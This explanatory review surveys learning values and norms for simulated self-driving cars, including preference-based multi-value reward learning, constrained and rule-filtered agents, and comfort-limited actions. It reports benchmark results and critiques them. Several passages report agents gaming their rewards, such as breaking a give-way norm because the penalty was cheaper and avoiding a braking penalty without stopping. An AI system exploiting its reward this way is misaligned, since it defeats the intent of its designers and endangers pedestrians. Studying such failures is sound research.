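The overall question alone would not show why someone picks a slow, smooth trip over a fast, bumpy one. They may care a lot about comfort, or they may count things as uncomfortable that other people don't notice. The separate answers establish what counts as comfortable, so the overall answers can then be used to determine how much weight comfort gets.

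To turn answers into rewards, the program uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It converts the total rewards of two trips, A and B, into the probability that a person prefers A:

p(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose the safety reward learned so far adds up to −1 for trip A and −2 for trip B. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and exp(−2) about 0.14, the predicted probability that a person calls A safer is 0.37/(0.37 + 0.14), or about 0.73. If the difference were three points instead of one, the probability would be about 0.95. Training changes the reward only a little if the person says A, but if the person says B, the error is larger, and training raises B's total relative to A's.

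Each value has its own neural network, which takes in a state and an action and returns a single number as the reward. The designer names the values but doesn't set the penalty for a bump or a collision.

### Sorting people into groups

For the overall preferences, the program keeps up to 15 sets of weights. Training alternates between two steps. The program first assigns each person to the set of weights that best reproduces that person's answers. It then adjusts the weights and the reward networks to fit the answers of the people assigned to each set.

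The example of the town with two kinds of passenger illustrates the first step, with each of the four routes treated as a single trip. A newcomer prefers the market street to the short route, and the long clean route to the cobbled lane. The weights that favour achievement give the short route a score of 4.0 and the market street 2.2, so they match only the second preference. The weights that favour safety match both, so the newcomer joins the group with those weights.

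The program prioritizes learning what each value means over learning how important it is. When a value's reward fits the separate answers about that value less well than it did earlier in training, errors on that value count for more. Otherwise the program could improve its fit to the overall answers by distorting the meaning of a value such as comfort. The program sometimes adds or removes groups at random to avoid settling on a poor grouping, and it merges two groups whose weights are nearly the same.

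### Asking again while the car learns

A reward that fits a fixed set of comparisons can fail once a car trains on it, because the car may take trips unlike any that people have judged. The program therefore starts with a fixed set of comparisons. Once its rewards and weights fit those comparisons well enough, it lets the car drive and collects people's comparisons of the new trips.

One neural network drives for every group. It takes the state and a group's weights as inputs, so entering a group's weights gives that group's policy. The network learns by envelope Q-learning, a form of Q-learning for reward vectors.

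Learning values this way takes many answers. In the car experiment, the program asked 15 randomly chosen people about 200 pairs of trips after every 800 driving steps, for 200,000 steps, which makes 250 rounds and 750,000 judged pairs. With 28 people and four questions per pair, each person would answer about 107,000 questions. At five seconds per answer, this would take almost 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real-world use requires fewer questions.

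The people are simulated, but a real person could answer each question, because the new method's questions are only about that person's own priorities. In PbMORL, the existing method used for comparison, a question can be about preferences under any set of weights, so a cautious passenger might have to say what somebody in a hurry would choose.

### Twenty-eight simulated people

The people in the car experiment are simulated. The team treated the multi-valued car's original rewards as the true meaning of the three values. They had used those rewards to compute a front of 14 policies, each with its own set of weights, and they created two people with each set.

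For each person they generated 200 trips. Four in five came from the policy that is best for that person, with an occasional random action, and the rest from a car acting at random. They drew 200 comparisons per person for each of the four questions and used half for training and half for testing. They ran every method ten times on the same data with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices.

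They compared the new method with three others:

- Envelope Q-learning with the original rewards, which has no values to learn and serves as the reference.
- SVSL, their own method from 2025, which learns rewards and groups from the fixed comparisons only. A car then trains on the result.
- PbMORL, which keeps asking questions during training but doesn't form groups. The team gave it 28 evenly spaced sets of weights, assigned each person to the best-fitting set and dropped the unused ones.

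### How well the program recovered the values

*Coherence* measures how well the learned meaning of a value matches what people mean by it. It is the share of test pairs that the learned reward orders as the person did, averaged over people. *Representativeness* is the same share for the overall preferences, using the weights of each person's group. Both run from 0 to 1. The averages over ten runs were:

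| Measure | New method | PbMORL | SVSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 4 to 6 | 5 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Representativeness | 0.908 | 0.890 | 0.771 |
| Coherence, achievement | 0.886 | 0.884 | 0.775 |
| Coherence, safety | 0.883 | 0.750 | 0.682 |
| Coherence, comfort | 0.748 | 0.649 | 0.628 |

The new method's clearest advantage over PbMORL is on safety, where it misorders about one pair in eight, compared with one in four for PbMORL. The two methods are level on achievement. The new method has a small lead in representativeness and uses fewer groups to achieve it.

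All three methods learned comfort less well than any other value, and even the new method gets a quarter of the comfort comparisons wrong. Ties may account for some of these errors. Two trips without a bump are equally comfortable, but a neural network hardly ever gives two different trips exactly the same total. But ties don't explain why the methods learned comfort less well than safety, since two trips without a collision also tie.

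For both the new method and PbMORL, representativeness is higher than the coherence of any single value. PbMORL predicts 89 per cent of people's overall preferences but gets more than a third of their comfort comparisons wrong. Errors on comfort presumably have little effect on the overall predictions when the trips also differ greatly in length, as purposeful and random trips usually do. A program can therefore predict people's choices well without learning what they mean by comfort, and a designer who checked only the overall predictions would miss this.

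The program found at most six groups, although the simulated people had 14 different value systems. This may not be a mistake, because different weights can rank most trips alike. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure how distinct the groups are by *conciseness*, the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. It was 0.044 for the new method, so those two groups disagreed on about one comparison in 23. However, each of the 14 value systems has its own best policy, and six groups allow at most six policies. At least 16 of the 28 people therefore get a car whose policy is not exactly the best one for them.

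The team combines the two measures by dividing one minus representativeness by one plus conciseness, so a lower score is better. The published score for the new method, 0.088, matches the result calculated from its averages. The published scores for PbMORL (0.130) and SVSL (0.139) don't match, since their averages give about 0.107 and 0.218. The new method ranks first on both the published and the recalculated scores.

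### How well the resulting cars drive

Good predictions about trips don't guarantee good driving, so the team also used the original rewards to compare the learned policies with the reference method's.

*Hypervolume* measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of policies covers. With two values, a policy with scores (x, y) covers the rectangle between that point and a fixed bad reference point, and the hypervolume is the total area covered, counting overlaps once. If the reference point is (0, 0), policies that score (3, 1) and (1, 2) cover 3 and 2 units and overlap by 1, so the hypervolume is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. With three values, the rectangles become boxes. A higher hypervolume is better.

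For each set of weights a person might have, the utility loss is the best weighted score among the reference policies minus the best among the learned policies. *Maximum utility loss* is the largest of these losses, so lower is better. If the reference set held the short and the long clean route and a learner had found only the long one, people with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would get 2.4 instead of 4.0, a loss of 1.6. People who cared only about achievement would lose six points.

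The team computed both measures for all the weights a method had considered and again for its final groups only.

| Measure | Reference | New method | PbMORL | SVSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies on the front, all weights | 14 | 8.9 | 15.6 | 4.4 |
| Policies on the front, groups only | 14 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| Hypervolume, all weights | 1.233 | 1.197 | 1.217 | 0.556 |
| Hypervolume, groups only | 1.233 | 1.175 | 1.191 | 0.475 |
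| Maximum utility loss, all weights | 0 | 1.152 | 1.102 | 14.763 |
| Maximum utility loss, groups only | 0 | 1.522 | 1.784 | 18.562 |

PbMORL and the new method perform about equally well on driving. PbMORL does better on both versions of hypervolume and on maximum utility loss for all weights, while the new method has the lower loss when only the final groups count. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.4 to 0.7 for the losses. PbMORL's lead in hypervolume for all weights is the most reliable difference, but PbMORL had 28 sets of weights to cover the front, while the new method had at most 15.

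The hypervolumes make the results look closer to the reference than they are. The scores are in units of 100,000, and the reference point is −40 on one value and −50 on the other two. If the −40 belongs to achievement and the car starts where it did in 2023, a single policy that makes the clean trip (6, 0, 0) would cover 46 × 50 × 50 = 115,000, or 1.15. That one policy would reach 93 per cent of the score of all 14, so the differences that matter are between 1.15 and 1.233.

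SVSL failed badly. Its rewards didn't carry over to the trips a car makes while learning, which supports asking questions during training. But SVSL also had far less to learn from, with 400 training answers per person compared with more than 100,000, so the experiment doesn't show whether new trips or more answers made the difference.

The team also tested the methods on a firefighting simulation with two values, where the new method did better than PbMORL on both measures of driving. Even there, only 47 per cent of the new method's groups had a policy that lay exactly on the true front. In some runs, two groups with different preferences ended up with the same policy. Two value systems can rank arbitrary trips differently and still lead to identical driving, because the trips they rank differently may never be the best available.

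### Collisions and norms in the results

None of the published measures counts collisions, bumps or breaches of a norm, and none gives a joint pass rate. The safety coherence of 0.883 describes how the learned reward ranks trips, most of which the trained car would never make.

Maximum utility loss gives a rough limit on the number of extra collisions. Somebody who cares only about safety loses ten points per collision, so a loss of 1.5 points would mean about 0.15 extra collisions per trip, or one every seven trips. The real number may be zero, since the largest loss may occur with quite different weights, but the published averages don't rule out 0.15.

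The simulated people also make the task easier than real ones would. They all mean the same thing by safety, because they share one reward function, and their overall preferences are weighted sums, as the program assumes. The experiment shows that the program can largely recover the values of such a society from its members' answers, but not whether real passengers resemble one. The 2025 method was tested on real people's choices between train journeys, but those were single decisions, not sequences of driving actions.

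The shared meaning also has the same limits as the original rewards. Those rewards don't represent giving way, so the program couldn't learn to do it from any number of questions.

### Learning one person's weights from behaviour

The 2026 work on individuals splits the task differently. The program learns the meaning of each value from comparisons, but it learns how much weight a person gives each value from that person's behaviour. The second step is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

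An example by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues shows why the meanings must then include sizes as well as orderings. A route through the city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the centre at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4. The driver therefore takes the motorway, although it is worse on efficiency. A program given only the ordering of the routes on each value could not predict this choice.

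People therefore grade each comparison by saying how much better one trip is than the other. The team proves that if a chain of graded comparisons links all the trips, and training fits those comparisons perfectly, the learned totals for the trips differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't change any preference. For people who cannot give precise grades, the team suggests having them rate each trip on a scale and computing the grade from the two ratings.

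They tested the method on a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai, with simulated drivers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program learned to choose the same routes as every driver, apart from ties. The weights it found were sometimes quite different from the true ones:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
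|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0 per cent |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3 per cent |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8 per cent |

The driver in the first row doesn't care about sustainability, yet the program gave sustainability a weight of 0.15. Fast roads on this map also save fuel, so a driver who wants to save only time takes the same routes as one who wants to save both time and fuel, and the program cannot tell them apart by their behaviour. The error is harmless on this map, but where faster roads use more fuel, the learned weights could lead to routes this driver would not choose. The test was also easier than it would have been with only a sample of trips, because the program had access to each driver's complete policy.

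This model has no explicit norms. It can represent a norm only through the consequences of breaking it, such as a chance of being fined. A car trained this way would therefore weigh the benefit of breaking a norm against the risk of being caught.

### One reward per person

An older line of work gives each person a separate reward and doesn't use shared meanings. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) try to learn social norms from demonstrations. Their program first finds a reward that explains each demonstrator's example runs. Another person then compares pairs of runs, and the program uses the answers to weight the demonstrators' rewards. It chooses each pair so that either answer would rule out many of the weights that are still possible.

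In one test, a simulated agent had to fight a fire in a 6-by-6 grid while six lost people needed help. The task reward covered only the fire, and MORAL learned the norm of helping people from 50 artificial demonstrations. After 25 comparisons, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps fighting the fire. After 1,000 comparisons, a rival method that learns a single reward from comparisons saved almost as many people, 5.62, but spent only 12 steps on the fire. The rival had neither the demonstrations nor the reward for the fire, so the number of comparisons overstates MORAL's advantage.

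A second test suggests how an agent could keep to a norm despite bad instructions. Two artificial demonstrators had different aims, but both avoided stepping on vases. Peschl and colleagues then gave 25 answers that always favoured the run with more broken vases, and the agent still learned to break fewer. Both rewards learned from the demonstrators penalised breaking vases, so no weighting of them could favour it. By the same reasoning, if every demonstrator gave way to pedestrians at crossings, a driving agent would do so too, even if a passenger always preferred the faster trip. Peschl and colleagues point out that this holds only if every demonstrator's reward leads to safe behaviour.

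They also tested unreliable answers, which the 2026 car experiment did not. When one answer in ten was random, the agent followed the intended preferences much less closely. Adding more random answers had a smaller effect. Even with three random answers in ten, well-chosen questions worked slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers.

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, also learn one reward per teacher, but from comparisons instead of demonstrations. They train a set of policies that balance the teachers differently, and each person concerned picks one instead of accepting a single compromise. Because each teacher has a separate reward, this design can handle two teachers who mean different things by safety. However, each component of the reward vector represents a person rather than a value, so a designer could see that a policy favours the second teacher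 over the first, but not whether it does so by giving up safety or comfort. The tests used simulated teachers and tasks such as landing a spacecraft and closing a drawer with a robot arm.

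## Experiments in driving simulators

In the grid-world, a car could go from two cells per step to a standstill without penalty. A driving simulator lets speed and steering vary almost continuously, so designers can measure how smoothly a car moves. The usual measures are acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If a car goes from braking at 2 m/s² to speeding up at 2 m/s² over one second, the jerk is 4 m/s³. If the change takes a tenth of a second, the length of one step in several simulators, the jerk is 40 m/s³. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, count accelerations below 1 m/s² as comfortable and those up to 2 m/s² as tolerable, and put the comfort threshold for jerk at about 1 m/s³.

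Simulators also add traffic. SUMO moves each vehicle along its lane by programmed driving rules, and CARLA renders a whole city for the car's cameras. MetaDrive and PufferDrive can load scenes that the self-driving car company Waymo recorded on real roads. These simulators produce far too many situations for a table of estimates like the multi-valued car's, so the agents below use neural networks. Their designers give a value a weight in the reward, set a limit on the harm to it, or remove the actions that would harm it, but none of them computes weights that provably enforce a ranking of values.

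### Rules the car cannot break

In an early example of training with a safety limit, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated car to turn left at a junction without traffic lights (*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*). A pedestrian could use any of three crossings, and another car could come from either side. The requirement, written in temporal logic, was that the car reach its goal without a collision, with a probability above 0.9999.

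Before training, a program used a coarse model of the junction to calculate, for every action in every state, the highest probability of meeting the requirement after that action. The learner could choose only actions whose probability was above the threshold. If no action qualified, the car took the safest one. This filter dealt with collisions, so the reward only had to encourage a quick crossing.

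The team tested each policy in 10,000 simulated trips:

| Other road users | Hand-written rules | Ordinary learning | Learning with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.05% collisions, 41.8 steps | 0.63% collisions, 22.7 steps | No collisions, 17.2 steps |
| Car | 2.18% collisions, 26.6 steps | 0.20% collisions, 14.8 steps | No collisions, 22.4 steps |
| Both | 3.62% collisions, 42.1 steps | 0.96% collisions, 22.2 steps | No collisions, 28.5 steps |

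The filter added about six steps to a trip when both road users were present. When there was only a pedestrian, the filtered car was faster and safer, probably because it had less to learn. The ordinary learner was hard to tune. Its safest usable policy came from a collision penalty of 1.5, and at a penalty of 5 the car never left its starting position.

The threshold allows 1 collision in 10,000 trips, but 10,000 trips without a collision don't confirm that it was met, since a true rate of 3 in 10,000 could still produce that result. The guarantee depends on the calculation, which is only as good as its model of how people walk and drive. Bouton and colleagues also simplified the calculation for the scene with both a pedestrian and a car by allowing actions that were acceptable for each separately, without calculating the joint risk.

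Someone has to write down the requirement that a filter enforces, which is difficult for unwritten customs such as how quickly to pull away. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines unbreakable rules with norms that are learned from data and can be broken. The method was tested in SUMO at a junction where a car driving from west to east must give way to a vehicle from the north. Every tenth of a second, the car speeds up, slows down or holds its speed. The reward is higher the faster the car covers each two metres, so any norm that slows it down also lowers its reward.

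The unbreakable rules cover priority at the junction, unsafe speeds and a limit of 50 km/h. If the car picks a speed that breaks one of them, the simulator substitutes the closest permitted speed. For the learned norms, a neural network learns from example drives to predict the normal range of speeds at each moment. Varys and colleagues describe these examples as simulated human behaviour, and generated them with SUMO's own driver model, using different top speeds and accelerations.

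A number between 0 and 1, called the agent's *reputation* w, connects the learned norms to the reward. The program multiplies every positive reward by w and enlarges every penalty as w falls, up to double. After each step, it updates w:

w_new = min( w + α(e^w − 1) + 0.001, δ )

Here δ is 1 if the car obeyed every norm, and it falls to 0 as the deviation from the permitted speeds grows to 1 km/h. At a deviation of 0.4 km/h, for example, w can be at most 0.6. The constant α sets how fast the reputation w recovers. With α = 10, good behaviour restores w from 0 to 1 in four steps (0.001, 0.012, 0.13, 1). With α = 0.1, recovery takes 45 steps, and every reward in the meantime is reduced. In a small grid test, cutting across a lawn scored best when recovery took four steps, but going around it scored best once recovery took nine or more.

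The team compared the combined agent at the junction with one that had only the rules and one that had only the learned norms.

| Agent | Time to cross | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Example drivers | 21.7 to 22.5 seconds | Stopped for the vehicle with priority |
| Rules only | About 15 seconds | Accelerated abruptly to avoid having to stop |
| Learned norms only | About 16 seconds | Accelerated normally, slowed down, then crossed without giving way |
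| Both, α = 10 or 0.5 | About 20 seconds | Crossed faster than the example drivers |
| Both, α = 0.1 | About 22.5 seconds | Drove much like the examples |

The rules-only agent drove legally but aggressively. The agent with only learned norms didn't stop at the junction, although it had examples of stopping there. Crash detection was switched off in this simulation. Varys and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only on data can't tell a mandatory norm from an optional one. The result can also be described in terms of reward, since this agent could break any norm, and 45 steps of reduced reward lowered its total less than waiting would have. It also learned some speeding from example drivers who broke the limit.

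A statistical test found no significant difference between the combined agent's speeds and those of the example drivers (p = 0.42), but found clear differences for the other two agents. The average deviation was 0.8 km/h. Since the examples came from a driver model, the agent resembles real people only as far as that model does. The team had to try three values of α before one worked, so the method reduces hand-tuning but does not eliminate it.

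### Moral principles as costs and rewards

Li and Okhrin set a limit on expected harm instead of on particular actions. They use a constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward:

maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

J is the expected total reward for driving, D is the expected total cost, and η is the cost budget, which the designer chooses. Training maximises J − λ(D − η), where λ is the weight on the cost. The designer does not have to choose λ, because training raises it when the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it when the cost is below the budget.

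The cost is based on risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The harm to each party rises with how much the collision changes its speed, and the lighter party's speed changes more. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian from the side at 10 metres per second, the published constants give a harm of about 0.07 for the pedestrian and 0.02 for the car, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 20 metres per second, the pedestrian's harm rises to 0.30.

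Three principles turn these risks into one cost. The first measures the average risk across everyone involved, the second measures the differences between people's risks, and the third measures the worst possible harm, however unlikely. All three have the same weight, so a car can still trade one against another within the limit, for example by lowering the average risk while distributing it less equally. The principles treat pedestrians and drivers alike, although a designer could give vulnerable people more weight.

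The agent trained in MetaDrive on 1,300 recorded Waymo scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Its ordinary reward covers speed, progress, jerk, arrival and collisions, with a penalty of 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle. A separate planner turns the agent's chosen speed and lane position into a smooth path. The team then tested it on 75 new scenes, with these average risks:

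| Agent | Risk to others | Risk to the car itself |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Risk to everyone as a penalty in the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Limit of 0.6 on the risk to the car itself | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Limit of 0.6 on the risk to everyone | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The limit on everyone's risk reduced the risk to others by 82 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the penalty, though a different penalty weight might have narrowed the gap. The selfish car also endangered others less than the car without any risk cost, presumably because making a collision less likely protects both parties. The ethical car was safer for its own passengers than the selfish one at limits of 0.6 and 0.75, a result Li and Okhrin emphasise, but at 1.0 the selfish car had the lower risk to itself, 0.025 against 0.031. The results also varied widely between scenes. For the ethical car, the standard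 deviation of the risk to others was 0.074, slightly more than the average.

Unlike a filter, the budget is not a guarantee. Risky moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the agent had to replay them more often than ordinary ones to learn from them. A version without this extra replay failed to stay within a budget of 1.0 in training. All the agents earned similar total rewards in training, but the effect on progress is hard to judge because the paper gives no arrival rates or travel times for the test scenes.

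In one of those scenes, the car followed a cyclist on a narrow road with a queue of oncoming traffic. The car without a risk cost overtook with very little room, while the ethical car stayed behind. A reward for speed favours overtaking, so the ethical car presumably made less progress.

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, apply moral theories to a single emergency decision. In each of 200 scenarios, braking can't prevent a collision, and the agent must keep going, swerve left or swerve right. Forty numbers describe each scenario in a format compatible with CARLA, but the agent never drove in the simulator. The utilitarian answer is the action that injures the fewest pedestrians, while the Kantian answer is always to keep going. An agent could get every Kantian answer right without looking at the scenario, so the team treats the Kantian condition only as a check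 that the software works.

The team also wrote both theories as rewards, with a utilitarian penalty proportional to the number of people injured and a Kantian penalty of 100 for swerving into anyone. Both penalties were off by default, and human preferences supplied 70 per cent of the reward. Two raters judged which outcome in each pair was more ethical. The agent gave the utilitarian answer in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. When the team removed the human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent.

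Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people and that the agent learned this preference. Two raters are too few to show what people in general prefer. The agent also never swerved left, although that was the correct utilitarian choice in half the scenarios. Never using an action can be a sign of failed training, and the Kantian check doesn't rule this out because a constant answer is easy to learn. The two accuracies may not be comparable. The first equals exactly 17 of the 40 test scenarios, but the second, 90.3 per cent, doesn't correspond to any whole number of correct answers out of 40.

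### Weights that change with the passenger or the scene

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* trains an agent in the CARLA simulator with a fixed core reward and four style rewards. A passenger can change the weights of the style rewards after training, whereas fixed weights would give every passenger the same compromise. The agent's neural network takes these weights and front-camera images as input. The team drew new weights at random for each training drive, so a single network learned to drive in many styles.

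The four style rewards are simple formulas. The comfort reward decreases with jerk and sudden changes in steering, throttle and speed, while the aggressiveness reward increases with strong acceleration and fast turning. A stationary car makes no sudden changes, so with comfort at full weight it would receive 1.2 points at every step. The core reward should prevent this, since it deducts 3.5 points for needless idling. It also covers collisions, leaving the road or lane, speeding and progress along the route. Its weight is fixed, so the weight on safety can't be lowered directly, but the penalty for a collision is finite and a style reward could still outweigh it.

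Changing the weights changed the car's driving as intended. In one right turn, the car reached a sideways acceleration of 4.2 m/s² with all the weight on aggressiveness and 0.9 m/s² with all of it on comfort. With all the weight on comfort, the car averaged about 2 m/s, while with all of it on speed, it peaked at 4.1 m/s. In 480 further drives, a higher weight on comfort lowered both speed and jerk, and a higher weight on aggressiveness raised acceleration and jerk. These differences were far too large to be due to chance.

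The agent drove much worse overall. Ten separately trained versions, tested on seven routes with 540 sets of weights each, completed 57 per cent of their routes on average. Their driving score, which also deducts for collisions and other infractions, averaged 42 per cent. Per hundred units of driving time, there were 0.40 collisions with vehicles and 0.38 with other objects. A different image-processing network halved the collisions with objects but more than doubled those with vehicles. The published averages combine all the weight settings, so they don't show whether the car drives more dangerously for an aggressive passenger.

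Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, let the passenger make three requests: fast, comfort and stop. A language model works out which one the passenger means, and each request has its own reward. They trained one SUMO agent to drive fast and another to drive comfortably, and both obey the request to stop. The fast reward gives up to 3 points for speed, while the comfort reward gives up to 1.5 and also subtracts the square of the jerk. Both rewards have the same penalties for breaking traffic rules and for collisions. In a test of 33 requests, the language model misread one of the eleven requests to stop as a request for comfort.

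Each agent drove 25 times without a collision, though a true collision rate as high as 11 per cent could still give that result. The comfortable car averaged 4.40 metres per second, about 2.5 per cent slower than the fast car's 4.51. It also stayed 6.4 seconds behind the vehicle in front, compared with 3.0 for the fast car. Its average jerk was 0.205 m/s³, but Braoui and colleagues don't report the fast car's jerk, so the gain in smoothness is unknown.

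The weights can also depend on the scene. Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning*, trained a car in CARLA to brake for pedestrians at a crossing that a parked vehicle partly or fully hides. The reward has components for safety, efficiency and smoothness. Three logical rules set the weight of safety, and three more set the weight of efficiency. For example, safety gets more weight when a pedestrian is on the crossing or a vehicle blocks the view of it, and efficiency gets more when the crossing is clear. Because the program's reading of the camera image is always uncertain, each rule holds to a degree between 0 and 1, and each weight is an average over its three rules.

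The hardest test had 50 pedestrians, of whom 40 per cent ran and 40 per cent crossed unexpectedly. The car finished without a collision in 97 of 100 drives when the parked vehicle hid part of the crossing and in 95 when it hid all of it. The team then retrained the car with some of the rules removed:

| Rules used in training | Drives completed without a collision, all traffic levels |
|---|---|
| All six | 95 to 99 per cent |
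| All efficiency rules, one safety rule | 2 to 11 per cent |
| One efficiency rule, all safety rules | 73 to 97 per cent |
| One efficiency rule, one safety rule | 79 to 94 per cent |

The car with only one rule for each value did far better than the car with three efficiency rules and one safety rule, so the balance between the weights matters more than the number of rules. With three safety rules and one efficiency rule, the car was overcautious and ran out of time in up to 19 per cent of drives in light traffic. Asodia and colleagues use the rules only in training, so nothing checks whether the trained car still follows them when it drives.

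### Comfort limits built into the actions

A reward that penalizes jerk still lets the car brake sharply if doing so earns enough reward elsewhere. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (September 2026) prevented this by allowing the car only actions within set limits on acceleration and jerk. They took the limits from earlier research. The "normal" profile reflects what seated passengers tolerate, and the "aggressive" profile reflects the extremes of observed human driving.

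The permitted steering depends on speed, because the sideways acceleration in a bend is the square of the speed divided by the bend's radius. With a limit of 2 m/s², a car travelling at 5 m/s can take a bend with a radius of 12.5 m, but at 20 m/s the radius must be at least 200 m. Cutting a fixed set of steering commands back to this limit makes most of them identical at high speed, so the car can no longer steer finely. The team's adaptive method recalculates the permitted range at every step and spreads all 91 combinations of acceleration and steering across it. The middle option usually repeats the previous action.

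The driving agents were trained in PufferDrive on 80,000 Waymo scenes and tested on 10,000 others, each lasting 9.1 seconds. The reward covers only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road, not comfort.

| Actions available | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comfort limits | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Aggressive limits, commands cut back | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
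| Aggressive limits, adaptive | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Normal limits, commands cut back | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% |
| Normal limits, adaptive | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

When no limits were imposed, the cars exceeded even the aggressive profile's limits on more than a quarter of their steps, with jerk up to 46 times the permitted maximum. Imposing the limits eliminated almost all of these violations. The adaptive method was only slightly better than cutting commands back, and it had slightly more collisions under the normal limits.

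The simulator removes a car as soon as it collides or leaves the road, so any car that reaches its goal has avoided both. With the limits in force, it has also stayed within the comfort profile, apart from rare violations. The share of cars that reach the goal is therefore close to the share that arrive safely and comfortably, which none of the other simulator studies reports. About 97 per cent of cars reach the goal with the aggressive limits and 93 per cent with the normal ones.

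The normal limits lowered the arrival rate by six percentage points. Cars still on the road when the scene ended account for about 3.3 of these points, extra collisions for 1.8 and extra departures from the road for 0.9. Collisions more than tripled under the aggressive limits and nearly quintupled under the normal ones. The car may not brake uncomfortably even to avoid a crash, so in an emergency this design puts comfort above safety, the reverse of the ranking given to the multi-valued car.

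Rothenhäusler and colleagues reply that the aggressive profile still allows everything a human driver would do and that a designer can choose looser limits. They also argue that the collision rate without limits was low partly because the simulator let cars escape through abrupt manoeuvres that no passenger would accept. But most passengers would accept a painful stop to avoid hitting a child. The experiment doesn't separate emergency braking that a real car could perform from movements that only the simulator allows, so it can't show how many of the extra collisions under the limits a real car would have. For comfort, a penalty may suit passengers better than an absolute limit, because they would want the car to exceed the limit in an emergency.

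### What each design costs in progress

The studies protect different values in different ways. The Ethical Decision Head is missing from this comparison because its agent doesn't drive.

| Study | Weighted in the reward | Limits and rules | Built into the actions | Effect on progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouton and colleagues | Arrival, time | Chance of a collision | None | 6 steps slower than ordinary learning with a car and a pedestrian, 5 steps faster with a pedestrian alone |
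| Varys and colleagues | Speed, learned driving norms | Priority, speed limit, safe speeds | None | 7.5 seconds slower than with rules only |
| Li and Okhrin | Speed, progress, jerk, collisions | Budget for risk | Smooth paths | No separate figure |
| *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* | Core driving and four styles | None | None | 57 per cent of the route completed, averaged over all styles |
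| Braoui and colleagues | Speed, distance to other cars, jerk, traffic rules, collisions | None | None | Comfort 2.5 per cent slower than fast |
| Asodia and colleagues | Safety, efficiency, smoothness | None | None | No timeouts with all six rules |
| Rothenhäusler and colleagues | Arrival, collisions, leaving the road | None | Acceleration and jerk | 2 to 6 points fewer arrivals |

Every design includes progress as a weighted term in the reward, and none sets a minimum for it. An agent whose safety limit is too strict can therefore stop making progress without breaking any requirement, like the parked car in the earlier example. In these studies, the limits on collisions and traffic rules slowed the cars moderately, and in one case not at all. A slower trip isn't always worse. The combined agent took 7.5 seconds longer at the SUMO junction, mostly because it accelerated gently and waited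 its turn, as the example drivers did.

### Pedestrians in the simulations

Four of the seven driving studies clearly include pedestrians. The studies by Varys and colleagues and by Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe only vehicles. The CARLA agent with adjustable styles drives in what its developers call mixed traffic, but they report no separate results for pedestrians.

In the studies that include pedestrians, the pedestrians seldom react to the car. Bouton and colleagues' pedestrian walks at about 1 metre per second, with random variation, whatever the car does. Li and Okhrin calculate the risk to pedestrians and cyclists from their recorded paths, with some random error added. If the simulated people also follow those paths, they ignore the car, like the pedestrians in the grid-world.

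None of the studies reports how often the car gave way to a waiting pedestrian. Braoui and colleagues come closest, with a reward of 2 points for stopping at an occupied crossing and a penalty of 10 for driving through. Their first version penalised the car for failing to brake within a set distance, but the car either stopped too early or learned to avoid the penalty without stopping. They solved this by placing an invisible vehicle at the stop line whenever a pedestrian was crossing, so the car stopped as it would behind traffic. However, the car detects only people who are already crossing, so it does not respond to someone waiting at the kerb. The published results cover collisions, speeds and distances to other cars, but not how often the car stopped for a pedestrian.

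In a sample drive from Asodia and colleagues, the car stopped for people on the crossing but briefly started moving again while some were still on it. Such a false start doesn't lower the success rate as long as the car touches nobody.

A car may also give way when it doesn't have to. In one of Li and Okhrin's scenes, another vehicle turned into the main road, where the ethical car had right of way. The ethical car let it in, while two of the three comparison cars collided with it. Yielding was sensible, but the car did it because of the estimated risk, not because of a rule about who goes first. The same car might drive on in front of a pedestrian waiting at a crossing if it predicted a low risk of collision.

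### Why the results cannot be ranked

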